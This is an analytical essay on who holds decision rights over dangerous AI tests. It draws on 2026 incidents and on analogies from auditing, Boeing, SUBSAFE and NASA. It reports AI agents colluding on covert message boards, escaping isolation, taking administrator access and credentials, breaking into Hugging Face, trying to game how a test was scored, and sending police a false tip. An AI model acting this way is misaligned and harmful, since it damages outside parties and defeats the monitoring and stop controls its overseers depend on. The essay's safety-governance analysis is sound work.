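Some of the missing protection had little to do with measuring ability. OpenAI has automatic monitors that read the reasoning these models write out as they work and look for signs of trouble. Because the monitors only read and raise an alarm, they should not lower a model's score. OpenAI ran them on many of its advanced training runs and on most in-house use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a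 day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying what the agents had done.

Switching off safeguards for a test is a kind of exception. SR 11-7, the old American guidance on banks' models, called for a bank that made an exception to add other controls while it lasted. OpenAI isolated the agents and had tested the isolation, but because nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning, the tests depended heavily on that isolation.

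The test also gave the agents a reason to cheat. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and its creators have said that some tasks may be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Whoever prepared the evaluation could have removed them, but unsolved tasks are also the kind that would reveal a sudden jump in ability.

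### The warnings in May, June and July

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but from 12 May agents left messages for one another on a shared internal service that supplied software packages. In late May, an internal team saw an agent doing this and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom the team told.

A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff "determined" this, but OpenAI's wording does not make clear whether they could stop the run or only recommend stopping it. The agents had gained administrator access to the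 service the day before the alert, and they kept it for another week.

On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. Responders found the administrator-level break-in the next day. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. The hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July.

These were sensible repairs to a compromised service, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or see why agents' communication mattered. One team had seen the board in May, and responders had linked it to ExploitGym only eight days earlier. If the leaders had known this, they might have asked whether the models were safe to run at all, as well as whether the service was working again. OpenAI now says that behaviour like this does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident,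 so recognising it can require several specialist teams.

Within about a day of the restart, agents had found another way onto the internet and built a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not learn of its agents' part in the break-in until a week after it happened.

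OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after another security alert. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 that day. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool, and gained administrator access to a research cluster. The alert concerned only unusual use of credentials, so staff first had to discover that a test was causing it. But the system kept running while they looked for the fault, as happened at Knight Capital.

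### Who was responsible for the tests?

OpenAI's technical report is nearly forty pages long and gives the times of many events to the minute, but it contains little about who had authority over the tests.

| Responsibility | Who held it, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Designing and running the evaluation | No team named |
| Isolating the agents | No team named |
| Monitoring | No team named; incident responders investigated the alerts |
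| Stopping a run | On-call staff advised against it on 27 June; responders did it on 19 July |
| Approving the restart on 7 July | Nobody named |

OpenAI credits its security team with the repairs in early July. Fortune reports that the company's monitoring failed to alert the AI researchers conducting the evaluation, but those researchers could work in a safety, security or ordinary research department. OpenAI runs these tests to make its models safer, but that doesn't show that a safety team ran this one, since a research team can run a safety test as part of developing a model.

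The report establishes that the people who saw the warning signs and the people who led the July response did not share what they knew. It leaves open whether this was a failure of a safety team that owned a dangerous system or of a research team that bypassed its safety gate, so it would be a mistake to count it as either. Any single team that both monitored the agents and could stop them would have had a better chance, whether or not safety was its main job.

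OpenAI seems to think authority was unclear, since its action plan includes clarifying who decides whether to pause an activity, isolate a system or approve its return to use.

*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, criticises the company's report for including none of its employees' reasoning. That reasoning matters for decision rights because the right fix depends on it. If the on-call staff underestimated the danger on 27 June, OpenAI needs better training and clearer rules about what counts as serious. If they recognised the danger but hesitated to interrupt colleagues' work, it needs responders with more independence or a stronger mandate.

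### What METR's inquiry left out

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at the company. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

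The inquiry examined the agents' actions. It did not cover the earlier incidents during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation process or its planned repairs, so it left out the late-May warning and the slow response of 19 July. OpenAI included 27 June in the period under study, but nearly all the transcripts the investigators read dated from 7 July or later, and they did not ask why staff let the run continue. They also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

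Even within these limits, the investigators could not read everything in the roughly 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and they say their data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except the general scope and terms of the work, and it let them quote only thirty snippets of the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators say that, except where they state otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also disclose that they considered whether a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

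OpenAI was otherwise fairly generous. It had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, the last time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps. The resulting account of how the agents behaved is useful. The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia had a much wider task, and could criticise how NASA divided authority and funding. Learning the same about OpenAI would require interviews with the on-call staff and the messages they exchanged in May, June and July.

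### A misunderstanding at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review about 141,000 of its own hacking evaluation runs. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that three Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its outside evaluation partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models therefore did not need to break out of the test environment to reach those systems. Anthropic had also told the models that they had no internet access, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real.

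The search had missed a set of transcripts. While collecting material for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to a real system in January. The same partner had built all four evaluations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found nothing else as serious.

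When one company builds a test environment and another supplies the model, each can assume that the other has checked the connection. JPMorgan and its model reviewers had a similar problem with a spreadsheet that nobody automated. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

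This happened although Anthropic's security team already had broad authority. In April the team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took priority over research where necessary. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. But the company concedes that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they happened, but usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A shared safety layer could not protect an outside partner's computers because they did not run on it.

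Anthropic has since taken over setting some of the requirements. Any organisation that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards must now commit to a list of practices. The test environment has no internet access by default, and the organisation must verify this before every evaluation. It must also confirm that each task is solvable in principle, tell the model what is out of bounds, and run a monitor that ends the exercise if the model goes out of bounds. Anthropic paused hacking evaluations of unreleased models by outside organisations until these rules were in place, and says that it follows the rules itself.

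### A gate that could not keep up

Anthropic also reports problems with an internal gate. Models learn partly by attempting tasks in artificial environments, and an environment that is broken or easy to cheat can teach them bad habits. Anthropic used automated monitors to flag such environments and human reviewers to check the flags. By spring 2026, its teams were producing environments faster than the monitors and reviewers could vet them, and reviewers sometimes dismissed a correct warning as a false alarm.

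In April Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for about a month, and during the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. The builders tested and repaired their own, while separate quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the review process. Every repaired environment then needed a new certificate before anyone could use it for training.

The division of work is sensible, since the builders know their environments best and somebody else certifies the result. But making it work required a complete halt. A reviewer facing a growing queue will learn little about each environment, like the boss with too many subordinates in Aghion and Tirole's model. Anthropic suspects that the effort prevented worse incidents, and that the flaws it missed may have contributed to those that did occur. To test the idea, Anthropic trained a model on 80 faulty environments, and the model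 became willing to attack simulated outside systems to complete a task. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much in the same simulations.

### When a safety body runs the test

One incident bears on ownership by safety specialists. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own hacking test of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on, as was standard for it at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

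The institute had a safety purpose, controlled the test and was not rushing a product to market, yet it chose a design that let the model reach outsiders. It no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests. Like CrowdStrike's outage, the incident shows that people whose job is to prevent harm can make a serious design mistake in a system they own.

It cannot show whether they make more or fewer such mistakes than others would. The institute also differs from a safety team inside an AI company, which could have known more about how the model behaved and had more say over its training. But a company that gives its safety team ownership of dangerous tests should not expect that to replace a second opinion on how the tests are designed.

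### The false tip to the police

In October Anthropic published more cases from evaluations and internal use that it had run itself. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that ran commands on other people's servers, submitted sensitive forms, reached data behind a paywall or access control, and got around limits on their own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal and considers the cases much less severe than those it reported in the summer. It briefed the White House and notified each agency.

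In the best-known case, staff had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it came across a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, though the page had no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

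Using saved copies of web pages, or software that blocked all form submissions, would have prevented the tip without relying on the model to interpret an instruction well. A longer list of prohibitions would have helped less, because any such list will be incomplete.

According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police first heard of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, then found it in their records, marked as spam. Anthropic had checked its recent evaluations in August, but that check covered unreleased models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was already on sale. This may be why Anthropic didn't find the tip until late September.

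| Incident | Who ran or built the test | Time from the event to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI | 9 days from the first break-in |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 gains access to a real system | An outside partner of Anthropic | About seven months |
| False tip to the police | Anthropic | 72 days |

The delays partly reflect how noticeable each incident was. OpenAI's agents set off security alarms on the company's own network, while a single web form submission looks like ordinary traffic. But a reviewer's power to stop an action is of little use if the company doesn't read its logs until months later.

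Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This goes further than its earlier pause, which covered hacking evaluations and some risky training. It also puts the burden of proof on those who want access restored. The public accounts do not identify who at Anthropic will decide whether the monitoring is good enough.

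### How OpenAI redistributed its decision rights

After the incident, OpenAI improved its isolation and stopped letting the teams that run evaluations choose whether to monitor them. Reasoning monitors are now compulsory whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, and whenever an Astra-class model uses tools for any purpose. Constantin reports that monitoring takes 20% more computing power, so a team short of it might well leave out a monitor that was optional.

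The rule on stopping has also changed. Staff must now pause after a severe alert unless they can dismiss it within 30 minutes. Under this rule, the on-call staff on 27 June would have had to show that the agents were not doing anything dangerous, which they could not have done. However, the rule covers alerts from the reasoning monitors, and the June alert came from a network security tool. The rule also depends on staff answering the alert. In August, OpenAI was still building the software that would end an evaluation if nobody did.

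In September OpenAI published guidelines that would make part of this automatic. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a training run should pause by itself if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. But a responder could acknowledge an alert within a minute and then investigate for five hours while the agents carried on. Only the 30-minute rule covers that case, and it depends on the responder following it.

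OpenAI has also promised clearer rules about who may approve a restart. These rules deserve as much attention as the power to stop, because the agents broke into Hugging Face only after the evaluations resumed on 7 July. A rule could require whoever approves a restart to ask every team that has worked with the model whether it has seen any unexplained behaviour. That would have given the team from late May an obvious moment to speak up.

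OpenAI used its power to stop work far more freely once the incident was public. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. It moved staff to security and safety work while training of its latest models was paused, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. Because these pauses were expensive, they are evidence that OpenAI's leaders will accept delay, but they are weaker evidence that anyone would order such a pause in response to an early warning, before another company had announced a break-in.

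The September guidelines are the most ambitious change, because they add a gate before training continues. The team responsible for a run explains in writing why the run is safe, including how the team trains the model to behave, isolates it and monitors it. Another employee looks for flaws in this case, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissent, to which the team must reply. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a flaw that undermines the case, OpenAI should be ready to pause all related training immediately.

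The head of safety's veto is stronger than the Safety Advisory Group's power over releases, which is limited to making recommendations. But the senior leader of each run is responsible for the safety case and the response to any incident, and OpenAI counts this in performance reviews. Research staff therefore still own training, while safety staff get an earlier and firmer gate. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases like those used in aviation or nuclear power. The company was reportedly still putting the guidelines into practice in September, so nobody can yet say how often a reviewer will use the veto.

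## Can a safety team build a system without losing the independence to object to it?

A safety team can probably build a system and still object to it, as long as the people who approve it did not build it and product managers have no power over their careers. The evidence that building a system harms a reviewer's judgement is weaker than many rules imply. There is stronger evidence that pressure from managers harms it, and Boeing is the best-documented case.

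### Auditors who designed their clients' systems

An outside auditor checks whether a company's accounts are accurate. In the 1990s, American audit firms also sold their clients other services, including the design of the computer systems that produced those accounts. Auditors then had to test systems their own colleagues had built, and their firm risked losing a large fee if they criticised the result. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress banned audit firms from designing these systems for companies they audit.

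*Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) tested whether the ban addressed a real problem. If self-review makes audits worse, companies that paid their auditors to design systems should have corrected their published accounts more often. The paper compared the auditor fees of companies that made such corrections, called restatements, between 1995 and 2000 with those of similar companies that did not. A news report on the research, *Study: Tax Work Doesn’t Compromise Auditor Objectivity*, puts the sample at 382 companies with restatements and 443 without.

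Kinney and colleagues found no statistically significant link between restatements and the fees companies paid their auditors to design financial systems or do internal audits. Companies that bought tax services from their auditors restated less often. Only fees for unspecified services were associated with more restatements.

One explanation is that an auditor who does other work for a client learns things that improve the audit. A safety engineer who has built an agent likewise knows its weak points. If self-review makes auditors less critical but better informed, the two effects could cancel out, and the study would find nothing even though some independence had been lost. Congress had to allow or ban the practice, so the net effect was what mattered. An AI company can also have the builders supply evidence for a separate reviewer to judge, an option SR 11-7 gave to banks.

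The result is also less reassuring than it looks, because a restatement requires somebody to admit the error. An auditor who has stopped being critical may let a false figure stand, and that company would count as a success. The sample was also fairly small for detecting a difference. If 6% of the restating companies and 4% of the others had bought system design from their auditors, a simple comparison of groups this size would miss the difference about three times in four.

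Audit firms can be sued for a bad audit and lose other clients over it. A safety team inside an AI company faces neither risk, so it may have less reason to stay critical of its own work.

### Gaining influence by making tools

Building things can also make colleagues more willing to listen. *How experts gain influence* (Mikes, Hall and Millo, 2013) compared the risk managers of two British banks, which it calls Saxon and Anglo. The two groups had the same influence on paper, but Saxon's risk managers took part in critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside their own specialities.

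Mikes and colleagues attribute the difference to four skills: finding new uses for one's expertise, making tools, working with others and explaining technical matters to people outside the field. Saxon's risk managers were strong in all four and Anglo's in only some. *How do risk managers become influential?*, a longer academic account of the two banks by Hall, Mikes and Millo, draws on five years of observation and gives toolmaking a central role. Toolmaking here means adopting, using and reworking tools, such as a method for reporting risks, while staying in personal contact with the managers who make decisions.

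A safety team that stays out of building altogether and only reviews may end up like Anglo's, with full formal powers but few people who seek its opinion. If Larkfield's safety team ran the credential service that every engineer used, it would talk to product teams every week, and its objections would carry more weight.

Two banks is a very small sample, though, and the researchers came up with their explanation after seeing the difference. The influence may also have come before the tools, since a respected group can more easily get the money to build them. Greater influence doesn't necessarily mean fewer losses, either. Managers may welcome a tool because it helps them get proposals approved, in which case the toolmakers could become popular by objecting less.

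### Boeing's engineers and the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can fly it. It has too few staff to check every part of a design, so it lets the manufacturer's engineers do much of the checking on its behalf. For decades the FAA appointed these engineers one by one, and they answered to it directly. Under a newer scheme, which Boeing joined in 2009, Boeing chose the engineers and its managers supervised them. An FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw the about 1,500 Boeing employees who worked in the scheme.

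One of the aircraft they helped certify was the 737 MAX. It had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

According to the final report of the US House transport committee (2020), in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. At least four of the FAA's representatives inside Boeing knew of this test, and none of them told the FAA. The report also describes how Boeing staff worried in 2013 that presenting MCAS as a new function might require more certification work and more pilot training. They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing function, and one of the FAA's representatives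 agreed. Google's developers avoided launch reviews in much the same way, but at Boeing a person who was supposed to act for the FAA approved the description.

The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, when work on certifying the MAX was at its height. Of the representatives who answered, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, also found signs of undue pressure and recommended that the representatives be able to talk to the FAA directly.

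None of this proves that pressure caused the mistakes with MCAS. The four representatives may have thought somebody else would report the test, or that Boeing had since dealt with the problem. FAA officials, who were under no pressure from Boeing's managers, also failed to understand how powerful MCAS had become, partly because Boeing had not told them clearly. In 2020, a committee appointed by the US transport secretary was more favourable to delegation, judging the certification system effective overall. Boeing's engineers knew far more about the aircraft than the FAA could have learned by itself, so ending delegation would have had drawbacks too.

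Congress kept delegation, but a December 2020 law gave the FAA a say over each delegate and banned manufacturers from interfering with delegates' work. Boeing also reorganised how delegates were supervised. In February 2024, an expert panel set up under that law found the new structure better but said it still left room for retaliation, particularly through salaries and layoff rankings.

That finding is useful to AI companies because it shows how reviewers come under pressure. A reviewer's formal right to refuse is worth little if the manager who wants the launch also decides the reviewer's pay. A safety team that owns a system has one advantage over Boeing's representatives, which is that its head is not a product manager. But once that head has promised the company's leaders an agent by the end of March, the same pressure can come from within the safety team.

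### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Safety staff also need to be able to object without losing their jobs. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI told the Journal the three had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The information reportedly went to an outside AI safety organisation.

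The researchers replied a week later in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, denying that they had mishandled anything. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. Korbak, who reported being told that the reason was how the communication with METR was handled, said that talking to METR was part of the job. METR had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust.

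OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three shared, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and both could be partly right. The researchers might have broken a rule for what they thought were good reasons, and OpenAI might have enforced it more strictly because the disclosures were embarrassing. A company has good reason to control who sees the details of its models, and safety staff should follow the same security rules as everyone else.

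The effect on other staff depends less on what happened than on what they believe happened. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes the researchers as writing that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". The researchers have an obvious interest in saying so, and no independent survey of OpenAI's staff is available to check it. But even a fully justified dismissal could discourage others from speaking up if they can't tell what would get them dismissed too.

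Two rules would help, and both would be fairly easy to adopt. A company could write down in advance what its safety staff may share with each outside assessor, so that nobody has to guess. It could also require the board's consent before dismissing anyone who holds a safety veto. Under a similar rule in EU banking law, a bank may not remove its head of risk management without the approval of the directors who supervise the executives. The company could still dismiss someone who holds a veto, but the manager whose launch was blocked could not do it alone.

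### Three separate powers in the Navy's submarines

In April 1963 the American submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep dive, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy concluded that a pipe had probably burst and that the crew could not bring the submarine back to the surface. Within months it set up SUBSAFE, a programme covering only the parts that keep water out of a submarine or help it surface after flooding.

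*Engineering a Safer World* (2011), by Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, describes how SUBSAFE divides authority among three groups. A project manager controls the budget and schedule, and chooses among technically acceptable designs. A technical authority decides which designs are acceptable, and only it can allow a departure from the requirements. A safety and quality office checks that the finished work meets them. The office relies on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning recorded facts, such as measurements and test results, that somebody else can verify. If the evidence for a part is missing, the Navy treats the part as uncertified even if everyone is confident it works.

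A project manager who is running late therefore can't relax a requirement, and the engineers who can relax it are not responsible for the schedule. The engineers in the technical authority may spend a lot of time helping to solve design problems, but this doesn't compromise the final check, because a different office carries it out. This is the most direct answer to the worry about self-review, since it lets the safety side of an organisation be deeply involved in design as long as it is not a single team.

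Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or about one every three years. It has lost only one since then, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification.

Chance cannot explain such a large drop, but other changes might. Some of the earlier losses involved primitive boats from around the First World War. After the *Thresher* sank, the Navy also improved its welding and pipe joints and gave submarines a more powerful emergency surfacing system. SUBSAFE staff receive yearly training about the disaster, which may matter as much as the division of authority. The programme also has a narrow scope, and engineers understand flooding. Nobody has an equally clear list of the parts of an AI agent that keep it from deceiving its users.

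### NASA's attempt to copy it

After the 2003 disaster, NASA followed the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's advice and set up an independent technical authority under its chief engineer. In 2006 it reorganised the system so that engineers and safety officers at its field centres exercised most of the authority. The projects they judge do not fund them.

The shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011, with no loss of crew, but this is weak evidence that the reform worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate, it would have had about a two in three chance of completing another 22 safely. Any improvement could also have come from other changes, since NASA had redesigned the fuel tank, begun to inspect the shuttle's heat shield in orbit, and planned for the crew to shelter in the space station if they found damage.

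A 2006 decision is more informative. Foam had come off the tank again on the first flight after the disaster. At the review before the second flight, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching until the agency had redesigned certain pieces of foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. He reasoned that any damage would threaten the shuttle more than the crew, who could wait in the space station for rescue. The two officials accepted that reasoning and did not appeal. The shuttle returned safely, but one safe flight is not enough to show that Griffin was right.

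The arrangement worked much better than it had in 2003, even though the independent officials were overruled. They had the information they needed and stated their objection before the launch, and one named person overruled them and gave reasons. Before the Columbia disaster, managers had been able to refuse requests for images without any record of the objection, who overruled it, or why.

### Outsiders working inside OpenAI

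A company can also look outside for independence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, says in a technical report that internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems, while outsiders bring independence and fresh perspectives. Placing outsiders inside the company is an attempt to get both. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) applies the familiar argument against late review to outsiders. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

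OpenAI announced its pilot with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether OpenAI could detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans to test the company's monitors. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

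Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in the most detail. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's tests detect problems such as deception. They can read models' raw reasoning and a large number of past transcripts. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant more access, but Transluce may publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

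Transluce controls what its report says, except that OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential material and it cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. The public will therefore learn nothing from this pilot about the models that may have the most privileges. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report, and Transluce can take disputes to the committee, which gives it information that does not pass through OpenAI's management.

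Apollo has accepted a similar restriction on interviews. In an explanation Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo says it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. If an assessor asked the on-call staff why they let the hacking tests continue on 27 June, OpenAI could probably keep their answer out of a report by declining to confirm it, because their reasons exist mainly in their memories.

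Several critics consider the assessors' access too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is reasonable for a security hole, which attackers could exploit, but less so for a finding about poor management.

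The disagreement became public within three weeks. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment to cover "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and objected to Apollo saying so while the two were still negotiating. Nightingale thinks the access would not let Apollo test the claims it had set out to test. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

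The talks were still going on in early December, so the scope may widen. But the dispute already shows a weakness in the arrangement, because what the assessors can find out depends on the company they are assessing. They are independent in the sense that OpenAI does not pay them or set their careers, and they can complain in public, which OpenAI's own staff can hardly do. But they hold none of the seven decision rights. If Transluce concluded that OpenAI's tests for deception were useless, somebody inside the company would have to act on that conclusion.

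### Larkfield's agent at three levels of privilege

Larkfield could divide its powers differently depending on what the coding agent can reach. At low privilege, the agent has no access to live systems. It reads the company's code and suggests changes, and an engineer has to merge each one. At medium privilege, it can merge changes to internal tools once they pass automated tests, and it gets hourly credentials for test systems. At high privilege, which Larkfield's leaders originally asked for, it can merge any code and holds production credentials.

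The table assigns the seven decision rights at each level. At high privilege, it divides the safety staff into three roles, an idea taken from SUBSAFE. Safety engineers build and run the controls around the agent. Validators, who have built no part of the system, test all of it. A technical authority, who could be one senior engineer reporting to the chief executive, sets the safety requirements and alone can waive them.

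| Decision right | Low privilege | Medium privilege | High privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set requirements | Tools team, starting from the safety team's standard list | Safety team for access, tools team for the rest | Technical authority for safety, tools team for the rest |
| Design | Tools team | Tools team, with a safety engineer from the first meeting | Tools team for the agent, safety engineers for its controls |
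| Build | Tools team | Tools team, using the safety team's credential service | Tools team for the agent, safety engineers for its controls |
| Run | Tools team | Tools team | Tools team for the agent, safety engineers for its controls |
| Monitor | Tools team | Both teams | Safety engineers, while validators read a sample of the logs |
| Stop | Either team | Either team | Either team's on-call engineer, or an automatic limit |
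| Approve release | Tools team | A safety reviewer who did not help with the design | Validators, whom only the chief executive can overrule, in writing |

The high-privilege controls are the credential service, the isolation of the agent, its monitor, and a final check that can block an action before it takes effect. The tools team keeps the work it does best.

In January the tools team would ask to use its permanent credential, and the technical authority would refuse while the change would still take only a few days. In March the validators would try attacks the safety engineers had not considered, such as hiding instructions in a bug report. If the agent obeyed them, the validators would refuse approval. The chief executive could still launch, as Griffin did at NASA, but would have to sign a document the board could read.

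Whoever approved the release should also have to approve any restart after a stop, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after a restart, and the company has not named anyone who approved it. Nobody who works on the tools team or controls its schedule should influence the validators' pay or whether they are laid off.

An agent can also move up a level without a launch. Larkfield's agent could start at low privilege and gain one permission at a time until it had production access. The credential service can prevent this by blocking any permission above the agent's approved level. The tools team would then have to ask for a new approval, because the agent would not work without it.

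### What the division costs

A low-privilege agent requires a few hours of work on a checklist. For a medium-privilege agent, a safety engineer might spend a day a week on it for eight weeks, and a reviewer might then need a week. That would take 13 working days in total and add about a week's delay.

High privilege requires many more staff. Larkfield might need three safety engineers, two validators and the technical authority. These six people would be equivalent to 1.5% of its 400 engineers, and they could serve other systems as well. Somebody also has to be available at night. Google's book on site reliability engineering recommends at least eight people for a rota at a single site, so that two can be on call at a time and each person serves only one week in four. Larkfield could fill most of those places from the tools team, if it trained the team's members and gave them clear authority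 to stop the agent.

If the validators needed four weeks after the agent was finished, Larkfield would miss its March deadline by about a month. It could shorten the delay by having them test the credential service while the tools team built the agent. It could also launch the medium-privilege version on time and add production access in late April. Engineers would get most of the benefit early, and the validators would be under less pressure to approve the rest. These figures are guesses about an invented company, but the validators would clearly be the bottleneck. Two people who need four weeks for each system can examine about 12 a year. If product teams submitted 20, a queue would form, as it did with Anthropic's training environments. Larkfield would then have to hire more validators or allow fewer high-privilege systems.

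A company with 40 engineers and two safety specialists could not keep the review of its safety controls independent. One specialist could build the controls and the other could test them, but a founder, who probably also set the launch date, would have to decide on waivers. When either specialist was on holiday, the other would be reviewing their own work. EU rules let smaller banks separate their validators less strictly, but an agent with production credentials can do more damage in an hour than a small bank's rating system.

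Hiring an outside validator would help, but the founder would control what the validator could see, as OpenAI controls what its assessors see. A high-privilege agent needs at least about three people outside the product team who understand it well enough to build its controls, set its requirements and test the result. A company that lacks them can keep the agent at medium privilege. It can also have the credential service stop issuing credentials when nobody on duty can shut the agent down.
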